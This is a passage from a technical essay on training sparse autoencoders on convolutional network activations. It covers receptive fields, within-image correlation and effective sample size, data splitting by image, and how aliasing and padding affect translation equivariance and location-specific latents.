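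The percentage is small partly because the images were enlarged. A square with 3.2% of the area is about 183 pixels wide, and if it stayed that size in a 224-pixel image, it would cover two thirds of the picture. Influence is also less concentrated in some convolutional networks. Ding and colleagues built one without attention whose filters are up to 31 cells wide, and the square with half the contribution covered 43.2% of the image.

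How much does this concentration reduce the overlap between neighbours? For direct neighbours, hardly at all. The ResNet that Luo and colleagues trained has a stride of 16 pixels, like layer 4a of InceptionV1. Suppose its effective diameter of 150 pixels spans four standard deviations of a Gaussian, so that $\sigma = 37.5$. The similarity of two such profiles whose centres are $d$ pixels apart (their inner product, scaled so that identical profiles score 1) is $\exp(-d^2/4\sigma^2)$:

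| Distance in cells | Shared width of the full 505-pixel field | Similarity of the influence profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 68% | 0.01 |

So in this example, the full receptive field gives a fair idea of how much input direct neighbours share, but a greatly exaggerated one for positions ten cells apart.

*Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports measurements from ResNet-50 in which the effective receptive field grew by roughly the same factor as the stride from one stage to the next. Its width in grid cells therefore stays about the same, which suggests that neighbours in deep layers have about as much effective input in common as neighbours in shallow ones. The shares in the InceptionV1 table generally rise with depth because they give full weight to the edges of the field, which have little influence.

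### Measuring correlation by distance

These studies measure how strongly pixels influence an activation, not how similar the activations at two positions are. The similarity is easy to measure directly. Run a set of images through the network and the trained SAE, put the codes back into their grids, and compute for each latent $m$

$$\rho_m(\delta) = \mathrm{Corr}\big(z_{m,p},\ z_{m,p+\delta}\big),$$

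where $p$ is a position, $\delta$ is an offset such as "one cell to the right", and the correlation runs over all images and all pairs with that offset. Plotting $\rho_m$ against distance shows how quickly the latent's activations become unrelated.

A latent's activations at neighbouring positions can be highly correlated because the latent follows local structure, such as the outline of a leaf, or because it is more active in some photographs than in others. A "grass" latent would show a positive correlation between any two positions if some of the photographs were all lawn and the rest had no grass. Shuffling the positions within each image and recomputing the correlation separates these two effects. The correlation that remains comes from the image as a whole, and any excess in the unshuffled correlation at short distances comes from closeness. The shuffled correlation is close to the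 intraclass correlation, which can be used to estimate how many independent samples an image is equivalent to. Shuffling between images as well would remove both effects and should give a value near zero.

Suppose a latent is active at 2% of positions. When it is active at one position, it is also active at the next position 40% of the time, and at a random other position in the same image 10% of the time. If we record only whether the latent is active, the correlation is $(0.40 - 0.02)/(1 - 0.02) \approx 0.39$ for neighbours and $(0.10 - 0.02)/(1 - 0.02) \approx 0.08$ for the shuffled control, so most of the correlation between neighbours is local. For latents this rare, the percentages are worth reporting alongside the correlation, because a few very large activations can dominate a correlation computed from activation values.

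Some details can spoil the comparison:

- Horizontal and vertical offsets need separate curves, because a latent for horizontal edges will probably stay active for longer along a row than down a column.
- If skies are usually at the top of photographs, a "sky" latent has a higher average there, and neighbouring positions will correlate for that reason alone. Subtracting each position's average over all images removes this effect.
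- One cell is 4 pixels at conv2d2 and 16 at layer 4a, so a comparison between layers should give distances in pixels too.

It also makes sense to measure the channel vectors themselves, since an SAE can give nearly identical neighbouring vectors different codes. Under TopK, a small change in the input can replace one latent in the top $k$ with another. Mencattini and colleagues measured dependence between patches in DINOv2, but that network uses attention, so their result can't replace a curve from InceptionV1.

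Such a curve wouldn't separate the correlation caused by overlapping receptive fields from the correlation already present in the photographs. Feeding the network noise that is independent at each pixel would remove the second source, as in the seven-pixel example. But a network trained on photographs may behave strangely on noise, and many latents might never become active.

### Where a latent fires and what makes it fire

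Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the places where it is most active. On a 14 × 14 grid over a 224-pixel image, each cell corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide. But at layer 4a, the activation in a cell can depend on pixels up to 85 pixels from the centre of its field, or about five cells away, so a latent that fires on a patch of grass may be responding to the dog beside it. A nearby cause is more likely because influence is concentrated near the centre of the field, but this pattern is an average over images and channels and may not hold for a particular latent.

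*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studies this problem in the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder is a vision transformer, and attention makes the problem worse because the cause of a latent's activation can lie anywhere in the image. Han and colleagues trained one SAE for each layer on 500 million image patches from ImageNet. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation, traces a latent's activation back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to score each input patch's contribution. They call the resulting map an effective receptive field too, although it describes one latent on one image, not an average profile.

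One latent, which Han and colleagues named "Despair", was most active on a patch of empty floor, but the contribution scores highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The researchers report that the latent fires only when pills appear together with a frowning face. The most active patch alone would not have shown what the latent represented.

To test the scores, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original one by one, highest-scoring first. If the scores identify the real cause, the latent's activation should recover quickly. They compared this order with one based on how active the latent was at each patch. Inserting patches by contribution score recovered the activation faster at all three layers shown (9, 16 and 22), with a modest improvement even for latents that fire close to their cause. Han and colleagues summarise each test by the area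 under its recovery curve but publish only the curves, so they give no number for the size of the advantage.

The test shows which patches are enough to restore the activation, at least on an otherwise blank image, which is unlike anything in the encoder's training data. It doesn't show that the most active patch is irrelevant. Han and colleagues also considered deleting patches from the full image, but left that test out because the activation fell to zero immediately whichever method chose the patches. One of those methods chose patches by activation, so the patch where a latent fires seems to matter as well. A follow-up paper, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), replaces "Causal" in the method's name with "Concept-Anchored" and describes the insertion test as a proxy, which seems a fairer description.

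Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 latents at each layer by hand and marked those whose strongest patches did not match their contribution maps. They found the most mismatches at layer 22, about 14, and very few before layer 9, though they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. Even at layer 22, the usual way of reading a latent pointed to roughly the right place for about 86 of the 100.

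A convolutional network should have less of this problem in its early layers, because its fields grow gradually and set a hard limit on how far away a cause can be. In InceptionV1 the limit is 9 pixels from the centre at conv2d2 and 45 at 3b. From 4b onwards it hardly excludes anything, and only the concentration of influence keeps causes close. Kim and colleagues do offer a way to trace causes in convolutional networks. They split each channel vector $v_j$ into the contributions $\hat v_{i \to j}$ of the positions $i$ in the layer below, and give each position the weight

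$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\langle \hat v_{i \to j},\, v_j \rangle}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}.$$

The contributions add up to $v_j$, so the weights add up to one. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives a map of which pixels produced that vector in that image. Kim and colleagues tested how well these maps explain the classifications of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but their insertion tests on SAE latents used only CLIP. It is therefore still unknown how often a latent in a convolutional network fires at a position away from the part of the image that caused it.

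Finding the cause also doesn't settle what a latent represents. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) addresses this by changing the latent at its most active patches and using a separate decoder to turn the altered representation back into an image. The change in the image suggests which property the latent encodes, but it also depends on how well the decoder works.

For a convolutional network, a simpler way to check where the cause lies is to blank out everything except a square window around the centre of the position's receptive field, then widen the window until the latent's activation returns. At layer 4a, a window of 171 pixels must restore the activation exactly, since nothing outside it can have an effect. If 43 pixels are enough to restore most of the activation, the cause is close to the cell where the latent fires. If it takes 150, a label based on that cell alone could well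 be wrong. The blank border can create an edge that the network responds to, so it would be sensible to repeat the check with a blurred border.

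## How many independent samples is one image worth?

Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent samples a group of related ones is worth, because they often interview several people from the same household or village. *Clustered Sampling Examples* (Junker, 2010) starts with a survey of married couples that estimates how many people are over 65. If both partners in every couple are the same age, interviewing $n$ couples produces $2n$ answers but only as much information as interviewing $n$ unrelated people. Channel vectors from one photograph raise the same problem, except that there may be 196 of them and they are only partly alike.

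### The design effect

Let $y$ be any number computed at each position, such as the activation of one latent or the loss of an SAE with fixed weights, and let $\sigma^2$ be its variance over all positions of all images. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between the values of $y$ at two different random positions in the same image. If we average $y$ over $m$ random positions in an image, the variance of the average is

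$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\big[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The $m\sigma^2$ comes from the positions themselves and the rest from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of positions. With $m$ independent values, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$, so the last bracket shows how much clustering inflates it. This factor is the design effect. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, divide the number of observations by it to get the effective sample size. For one image, that is

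$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

A set of $N$ independent images is worth $N$ times as much.

The variance also equals $\sigma^2\big[\rho + (1-\rho)/m\big]$. Taking more positions shrinks the second term but leaves the first alone, so the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. If $\rho$ is positive, an image can therefore never be worth more than $1/\rho$ samples, however fine its grid. The table shows what this means for three assumed values of $\rho$:

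| Positions per image | Worth at $\rho = 0.01$ | Worth at $\rho = 0.1$ | Worth at $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 49 (7 × 7 grid) | 33 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| 64 (8 × 8 grid) | 39 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 196 (14 × 14 grid) | 66 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

At $\rho = 0.1$, ten random positions provide more than half the effective sample size of the whole grid. Even a small $\rho$ matters when $m$ is large. In one of Junker's examples, a survey tests all 100 pupils in each of five schools. There $\rho$ is only 0.0383, but the design effect is 4.79, so the 500 pupils are worth about 104 independent ones.

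Estimating $\rho$ for a latent would be easy, because the design effect is approximately $m$ times the variance of the image averages, divided by the variance of the single values. Junker does this calculation with the grades of students in five four-person dormitory suites and gets a design effect of 2.13, which gives $\rho \approx (2.13 - 1)/3 \approx 0.38$. Gorton, Sharma, and He and colleagues don't report $\rho$ for their latents, so the calculations below also rely on assumed values.

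### Billions of vectors, about a million photographs

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so ten positions from each make 12.8 million vectors. If Gorton kept the same positions throughout, 5 billion training vectors would be about 390 passes. The paper gives about 500, which implies 10 million vectors, so one of the figures is probably rounded. At $\rho = 0.1$, the 12.8 million vectors are worth about 6.7 million independent ones. Drawing new positions on every pass would raise that number, but to no more than ten independent samples per image.

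If the same 12.8 million vectors came instead from all 196 positions of about 65,000 images, they would be worth only about 620,000 independent samples, less than a tenth as many.

Oversampling large activations also affects the effective sample size, because the samples then carry unequal weights. For quantities unrelated to the weights, Kalton and colleagues give a separate design effect of $1 + \mathrm{cv}^2$, where cv is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the earlier example of an image with norms 1, 1, 1 and 7, the corrected weights were 2.5 and 0.36, which gives a design effect of about 1.96. The correction made the average loss steadier, but it would roughly halve the effective sample size for a latent whose activation is unrelated to the norm.

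He and colleagues claim that training on every position "substantially" increases the number of effective samples. Compared with taking one position per image, using all 64 positions in their grid increases the number about 39-fold at $\rho = 0.01$, ninefold at 0.1 and threefold at 0.3. The claim is fair unless $\rho$ is high, but the increase is well short of 64-fold if $\rho$ is near 0.1. At $\rho = 0.1$, a training batch of 4,096 vectors from 64 images would be worth about 560 independent ones.

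Some of the images are portraits, which may behave differently. Suppose that exactly two of the 64 cells show the mouth in every portrait. If one random cell shows the mouth, another is slightly less likely to, so $\rho$ is negative. It equals $-1/63$, the lowest possible value for 64 positions, which makes the design effect zero. One portrait is therefore enough to find the exact share of cells that show a mouth. But it contains only one mouth, and the SAE needs examples of how mouths vary to learn a good direction for them.

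### When correlation fades with distance

The design effect formula needs only the average correlation between two positions, as long as the positions are random. If a researcher chooses particular positions, the correlation of each pair matters. For $m$ positions with equal variance, the same sum of variances and covariances gives

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m^2}{\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\rho_{pq}},$$

where $\rho_{pq}$ is the correlation between positions $p$ and $q$, and each position has a correlation of 1 with itself.

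Suppose that correlation halves with every step along a row or column, so that it is 0.5 for direct neighbours and 0.25 for diagonal ones. A full 14 × 14 grid is then worth 26.6 samples. For 16 positions, the layout makes a big difference:

- a solid 4 × 4 block is worth 3.8 samples;
- 16 random positions are worth 10.7 on average correlation;
- a 4 × 4 arrangement with four steps between neighbours is worth 13.3.

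Spacing positions out is therefore a cheap improvement on random sampling, although regular spacing could miss patterns that repeat at the same interval.

In this example, distant positions are almost uncorrelated, but in a real photograph they can be similar, as two distant patches of the same lawn are. Suppose that content shared across the whole photograph raises the correlation between positions $d$ steps apart to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^d$. The whole grid is then worth 7.5 samples instead of 26.6. With a constant correlation of 0.1 and no local correlation, it would be worth 9.6. So at these assumed values, the shared content causes most of the loss, and the extra similarity of close neighbours, including any from overlapping receptive fields, reduces the count by only about two samples.

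### The best number of positions per image

If new images were free, a researcher would take one position from each. In practice, each image has a cost $C$ for loading it and running it through the network, and each position has a cost $c$ for storing its vector and training on it. $N$ images then cost $N(C + mc)$. For a fixed budget, the lowest variance comes from minimising

$$(C + mc)\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

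Kalton and colleagues use this formula to plan a household survey. Adding a district costs 16 times as much as adding a household, and $\rho$ is 0.05, so they interview about 17 households per district. If adding an image takes 100 times the resources of adding a position and $\rho$ is 0.1, the best number of positions per image is 30. It rises to about 100 at $\rho = 0.01$ and falls to 15 at $\rho = 0.3$.

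When the best number of positions per image is 30, taking 15 or 60 increases the compute needed for the same precision by only 9%. Taking ten increases it by 24%, and taking all 196 increases it by 83%. On these assumptions, Gorton's choice of ten is reasonable, and keeping the whole grid is wasteful.

Kalton and colleagues warn against using the formula uncritically, and it has an obvious weakness here. Training many times on stored vectors multiplies $c$ but not $C$. If the cost ratio is 100 for a single pass and training accounts for nearly all of $c$, then 500 passes reduce the ratio to 0.2 and the best number of positions per image to between one and two. Using so few positions makes sense only if the researcher can get more images. A researcher who has already used all of ImageNet can't, and would still gain at least a little information from every extra position.

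### From averages to dictionaries

The design effect describes the precision of an average. It applies directly to the average loss of one SAE with fixed weights, but training fits the dictionary to the sample from a vast number of possible dictionaries. The resulting dictionary is not an average, so we can't infer its accuracy from an effective sample size of 6.7 million.

Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, deal with the search by bounding the error for all allowed dictionaries at once. With high probability, the average loss on $n$ independent samples differs from the expected loss by at most an amount that shrinks like

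$$\sqrt{\frac{h \log n}{n}},$$

where $h$ is the number of channels times the number of atoms. The expected loss of the dictionary that does best on the sample is then within twice this amount of the lowest possible.

With 512 channels and 8,192 atoms, $h$ is about 4.2 million. If the vectors have a maximum length and the loss includes an L1 penalty, the constants in the theorem imply that the bound is uninformative until $n$ reaches about 200 million, because below that it exceeds the largest loss a vector can have. The theorem covers the worst case, so an SAE may need fewer samples. It also assumes the best possible code for every vector, whereas an SAE computes its codes with a simple encoder. The rate is the useful part, and it implies that halving the error takes roughly four times as many independent samples.

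Channel vectors are not independent, but there is a version for dependent data. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, survey results that represent samples as points in a graph and link any two that may depend on each other. One of these results, Janson's inequality, divides the sample size by the graph's fractional chromatic number. This is roughly the number of groups needed to keep linked samples apart. If all $m$ positions in an image may depend on one another, each needs its own group, so the number is $m$. For $N$ images and a loss between 0 and 1, the chance that the average exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

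$$\exp\Big(-\frac{2Nm\,\varepsilon^2}{m}\Big) = \exp(-2N\varepsilon^2).$$

The number of positions cancels out, so the guarantee is the same as for one position per image. For vectors of limited length, Janson's inequality can replace the independence assumption in the proof by Gribonval and colleagues, with $N$ images in place of $n$ vectors. ImageNet's 1.28 million images are far too few for the guarantee to give a meaningful bound.

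This is pessimistic because the graph records whether two positions may depend on each other, but not how strongly. Without knowing the strength, we can't give a better guarantee, because the positions might all be identical. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) allows the dependence to weaken with distance in the graph. This approach could count an image as more than one sample if distant positions were nearly independent. It wouldn't help with the lawn, because the lawn's correlation doesn't fade with distance.

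Dependence between samples could also affect where training converges. In *Online matrix factorization for Markovian data and applications to Network Dictionary Learning*, Lyu, Needell and Balzano (2019) study an algorithm that updates a dictionary as samples arrive. They prove that it converges to dictionaries where the gradient of the expected loss is zero, even if each sample depends on the one before, provided that this dependence decays quickly enough. Under that condition, there is no need to thin the data to make the samples nearly independent.

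Lyu and colleagues compared two ways of sampling patches from a single picture by M. C. Escher. In one run they drew the patches independently, and in the other they moved the patch one pixel at a time in a random direction. After only a few iterations, the dictionary from the random walk looked more localised, which they attribute to the walk having explored only part of the picture. Their theorem covers the case where the walk continues indefinitely and eventually reaches the whole picture. Repeated passes over ImageNet can at best find a dictionary that suits the photographs in ImageNet.

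### Rare latents

Each latent has its own $\rho$, so one image can be worth a different number of samples for different latents. In surveys, $\rho$ also varies between variables. Kalton and colleagues note that it is near zero for age and sex but high for access to a village clinic, which either everyone in a village has or no one does. A latent for vertical edges is probably more like age and sex, and one for landing gear more like clinic access.

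For a rare latent, the number of images that contain its feature matters most. When a latent is inactive, the reconstruction error produces no gradient for its atom, so images without the feature don't help the SAE learn that atom's direction.

Suppose that a latent is active at one in 10,000 positions, or about 25,000 positions over all 14 × 14 grids in ImageNet. If it always occurs in patches of 20 cells, those activations come from only about 1,250 photographs. The design effect formula gives the same count, since $\rho$ is about 0.097, which makes the design effect 20, and 25,000 divided by 20 is 1,250. Sampling ten random positions per image would cut the number of vectors by 95% and still include the feature in about two thirds of those photographs.

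The patches will usually vary in size, which further lowers the effective number of samples. For clusters of sizes $b_i$, Kalton and colleagues replace the cluster size in the design effect with $b' = \sum b_i^2 / \sum b_i$. Their example has clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40, with an average size of 20 but a $b'$ of 26. If these were the numbers of active cells in five photographs, and the vectors within each photograph were identical, the 100 vectors would be worth $100/26 \approx 3.8$ samples rather than 5, because the photograph with 40 active cells would have more influence than the others.

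### More latents than photographs

Sharma trained an SAE on only 8,000 photographs, 80% of the 10,000 in the aircraft dataset. With a 7 × 7 grid per photograph, this gave about 392,000 training vectors. The SAE has 8,192 latents, slightly more than the number of photographs. At $\rho = 0.1$, the vectors are worth about 68,000 independent samples, or eight per latent. At $\rho = 0.3$, they are worth about 25,000, or three per latent.

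The SAE nevertheless explained 99.78% of the variance in vectors from about 1,000 test images. This is good evidence that it did more than memorise the training photographs, especially since Sharma kept the test images out of the classifier's training too. But the test images show the same 70 aircraft families, so the result may not extend to other kinds of images.

It is much weaker evidence that the latents represent real features. A ReLU SAE needs only 1,536 latents to rebuild any vector of 768 numbers exactly, with one latent for the positive values of each channel and another for the negative values. This SAE has more than five times as many. The sparsity penalty discourages this solution, but Sharma doesn't report how many latents are usually active. Sharma also doesn't mention fixing the length of the atoms, and the penalty is easy to evade if their length isn't fixed.

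A more informative test would divide the training photographs into two halves, train an SAE on each and check which latents appear in both. Since two SAEs can differ even when trained on identical data, the researcher would also need to train two on the same half for comparison. If latents agree much less across the halves than between two SAEs trained on the same half, they depend on which photographs were in the sample.

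The number of photographs also affects how convincing a latent's examples are. Sharma interpreted each latent from its 50 strongest test patches. For three of the eight latents chosen for closer study, all 50 patches came from a single family: the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 or the Dash 8. The test set has about 1,000 images across 70 families, an average of about 14 per family. Some families have more, but the 50 patches may well include several from the same photograph. Keeping only the strongest patch from each image would show how many separate examples there are.

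### Why test data must be split by image

Suppose a researcher flattens the 14 × 14 grids, shuffles the rows and puts a random 10% of them in a test set. On average, each test vector then has about 175 vectors from its own photograph in the training set, so the test loss is misleadingly low. If the researcher uses this loss to choose the number of latents or decide when to stop training, the SAE may be too large or trained for too long.

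Each image therefore belongs entirely in one set or the other, and so does any other group of related samples. If a diffusion model produces vectors at 50 denoising steps of one image, the vectors from all 50 steps belong in the same set. Neighbouring frames of a video also belong in the same set.

Splitting by image stops this leak, but test vectors from the same image are still correlated. Sharma's test set has about 49,000 vectors, 49 from each of 1,000 images. At $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect for 49 positions is 5.8, so a standard error that treats the vectors as independent would be too small by a factor of $\sqrt{5.8} \approx 2.4$. Averaging the loss within each image and computing the standard error from the 1,000 averages is safer, because it works for any $\rho$ and doesn't require estimating it.

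## Can one dictionary serve every position?

A position-wise SAE has one set of atoms for the whole grid, so the direction that represents dog fur in a corner must also represent it in the middle. This works if the network responds to fur the same way wherever it appears. Real networks do this only for some shifts, and less reliably near the edge of the picture, although convolution should in principle guarantee it everywhere.

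### Translation equivariance

A layer is translation equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the corresponding amount and changes nothing else. Let $x_p(X)$ be the channel vector at position $p$ for image $X$, let $S$ be the stride, and let $T_d$ shift an image by $d$ pixels. For a shift of $k$ whole strides, equivariance means

$$x_{p+k}(T_{kS}X) = x_p(X).$$

At layer 4a of InceptionV1, where the stride is 16 pixels, moving a dog 32 pixels to the right should move its channel vectors two cells to the right without changing their values. The same atoms would then fit the vectors equally well at either position, which justifies training one dictionary on vectors from all positions.

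Even with equivariance, some content can appear more often at some positions than at others. A "sky" latent, for example, will be active more often in the upper rows. This doesn't require a second dictionary, because the same atom can be active at different rates at different positions.

A position-wise SAE preserves whatever equivariance the layer has, because it applies the same encoder $E$ everywhere:

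$$z_{p+k}(T_{kS}X) = E\big(x_{p+k}(T_{kS}X)\big) = E\big(x_p(X)\big) = z_p(X).$$

The sparse autoencoder also can't add information about location, because it never receives the coordinates. If moving the same content to another position changes a latent's activation, the move must have changed the channel vector.

### Downsampling

Convolutional networks shrink the grid by keeping only some of their outputs, usually every second one. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, uses a row of eight numbers to show that this can change the output pattern when the input shifts. Max pooling over pairs turns 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted copy of the first output.

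Max pooling consists of two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and this step is equivariant. The second discards every other value, leaving either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on where the count starts. This is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sampling grid appears as a false, coarser pattern.

Zhang measured the effect in a VGG network (a plain stack of convolutions and pooling layers) trained on small images. The test compared the shifted feature map of an image with the feature map of the shifted image, for every possible shift. Images and convolutions wrapped around at the edges to avoid border effects. Before the first pooling layer, the two maps matched exactly. After it, they matched only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further pooling layer doubled that number. By the same rule, layer 4a of InceptionV1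 is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 16 pixels in both directions, or one in 256 whole-pixel shifts.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel and found that a network's top answer could change up to 30% of the time. That figure comes from images shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a black background. With ordinary crops, the top answers of VGG16 and ResNet-50 changed between 5% and 14% of the time, depending on the software package. The networks had learned to tolerate shifts mainly in images that resembled their training photographs.

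Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of predictions from early layers, and the rate rose with depth. A tiny change can flip a prediction when two classes are nearly tied, so these rates don't measure how far the channel vectors moved. They still suggest that sharing a dictionary is safer in early layers.

Recent work supports this explanation. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still traces the inconsistency to aliasing and strided sampling. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that accuracy on handwritten digits peaked where the shift matched the pooling stride and dipped in between. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) extends the analysis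 to normalisation layers. Layers equivariant to discrete shifts are equivariant to all translations if and only if they don't alias.

The standard remedy is to blur before discarding values. In Zhang's example, blurring brings the two rows much closer together, to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. With the strongest blur Zhang tried on ImageNet, ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of the same image the same label 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%, and its accuracy rose slightly.

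Azulay and Weiss explain why the gain is so small. Blurring a single spike and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on where the spike falls. Both rows add up to 8, but a unit with a threshold of 5 fires only for the second. Blurring therefore can't keep the layers after a threshold from being affected by the spike's position.

The same arithmetic applies to an SAE, whose encoder also has a threshold. Even if the network handled a half-stride shift perfectly, a latent could activate when the pattern's strength is concentrated in one cell but not when the shift divides it between two cells.

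Network designers can largely avoid aliasing. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigned a small vision transformer and raised its consistency under half-pixel shifts from 82.0% to 98.7% with no loss of accuracy. Such a redesign doesn't help a researcher who wants to understand InceptionV1, which already has aliasing.

### Padding

Shifting the picture by a whole number of strides avoids aliasing, but it still moves content towards or away from the surrounding zero padding, which is unlike anything in a photograph.

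Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, built a network with one 5 × 5 filter, zero padding and a final step that keeps only the largest response in the grid. They trained it to tell whether a patch was in the top-left or the bottom-right corner, which should be impossible if location has no effect. The network learned to do this perfectly. The filter can separate the two cases by responding most strongly in a cell above and to the left of the patch, because that cell lies outside the grid when the patch is in the top-left corner and the strong response never appears.

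The effect reaches far into the image. When Kayhan and van Gemert added black borders around the test images, a ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations with borders 128 pixels wide. By comparison, the center of a 224-pixel image is 112 pixels from the edge.

Networks can also learn to use location when the task doesn't require it. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a four-layer network to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, but placed one class near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. With zero padding, the network scored 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement but 8.4% when the heights were swapped, because it had mostly learned height instead of colour order. With enough padding for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, it scored 89.7% on both test sets.

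These networks all had a reason to learn location, because their training rewarded it. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers instead. They froze the classifier and trained a small readout on its feature maps to produce the same left-to-right ramp for every image. The score is the rank correlation between the readout's ramp and the true one, where 1 is perfect:

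| Input to the readout | Natural photographs | Plain white image |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 feature maps | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-152 feature maps | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The white image is the most convincing control because it is the same everywhere, while the content of a photograph might indicate the location. Without a border, an equivariant network would produce identical vectors at every position of the white image, and the readout could not determine position from them.

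Location was easier to read from deeper layers of VGG16, with a score of 0.10 for the first of its five stages and 0.66 for the last. The most relevant score for SAEs is 0.54, from a readout that used one position at a time. (This readout combined vectors from all five stages, so a single layer would probably score lower.) An SAE trained on such vectors therefore receives a fair amount of information about location, even though flattening has removed the coordinates.

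Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the score on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. Part of that drop may have come from disrupting the network in other ways, because Islam and colleagues kept weights that had been trained with padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, later concluded more firmly that networks without padding don't encode position.

Replacing zero padding with more plausible values seems to help only a little. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) predicted the missing values from nearby ones in a network that sharpens images, which improved quality slightly, mostly near the border. The network had learned to compensate for its errors there to about the same degree with every type of padding, including zeros. This compensation presumably uses some of the network's activations, which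 an SAE would also have to represent.

### What the dictionary has to absorb

The deeper the layer, the fewer shifts it handles exactly and the more of its grid lies on the border. For InceptionV1, the figures are:

| Layer | Grid | Stride | Whole-pixel shifts handled exactly | Cells on the outer edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 1 in 16 | 7% |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 8 | 1 in 64 | 14% |
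| 4a | 14 × 14 | 16 | 1 in 256 | 27% |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 32 | 1 in 1,024 | 49% |

Suppose the border adds a fixed direction to every channel vector in the top row. The SAE must either use a latent for this direction or leave it out of the reconstruction. With an L1 penalty, using a latent lowers the loss only if the strength of its feature exceeds $\lambda/2$, so the SAE will leave out weak border effects but may learn a "top edge" latent for strong ones. Such a latent is easy to recognise because it is active at the same positions in every image.

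The border's effect is harder to notice when it changes how the network represents particular content. The SAE might then learn one latent for grass in the interior and another for grass at the edge, and both would look like ordinary grass latents to someone who inspects only cropped patches.

Researchers can reduce both problems by leaving out positions near the edge, as "Activation Atlas" did. In deep layers this discards many of the samples, because the outer ring alone can be a quarter or half of the grid.

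Because of aliasing, a fine pattern such as a wire fence may give a somewhat different channel vector at each offset from the centre of a cell, and a stride of 16 allows many offsets. A broad pattern such as a cloud changes much less over 16 pixels, so one latent is probably enough for it. Photographs contain patterns at every offset, so the training data will include all the versions and one dictionary can serve the whole grid. However, the dictionary may need several latents for what a person would call one feature, and each of those latents will have fewer training examples.

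### Animals on the left, animals on the right

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, by Matthew Bozoukov, reports latents that may be specific to location. In layers 4b and 4c, some latents that draw mainly on the 5 × 5 filters seem to detect only animals on the left or right side of the picture, or animals facing left or right. Another latent, in 4c, detects animal faces near the bottom.

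Channels can genuinely encode location. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, found such channels in a network that labels every pixel in street scenes. They took pictures with pedestrians only in the left half, mirrored them, and ranked the channels by how much their average activation fell. Switching off the ten most left-specific channels lowered the labelling score for the left half by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for the ten most right-specific. But location is very informative in street scenes, where oncoming traffic is always on the same side. It is less useful for classifying ImageNet photographs, where a dog can be on either side.

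Bozoukov's latents also have a simpler explanation. At layer 4b, the receptive field is wider than the whole picture, so a latent can respond to an animal well to the left of the cell where it fires. A latent that detects animals to the left of its cell is equivariant, since the active cell moves with the animal. But in the pictures that activate it most, the animal will tend to be on the left, because there has to be a cell to its right.

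The choice of filters fits this explanation, because a 5 × 5 filter can compare cells on either side of its centre and a 1 × 1 filter can't. Location information from the padding, by contrast, is already in the vectors from earlier layers, so a 1 × 1 filter could read it too. The latents also distinguish which way an animal faces, which suggests that they respond to the arrangement of its parts. If photographers tend to leave space in front of an animal, the direction it faces could then correlate with the side of the image it appears on.

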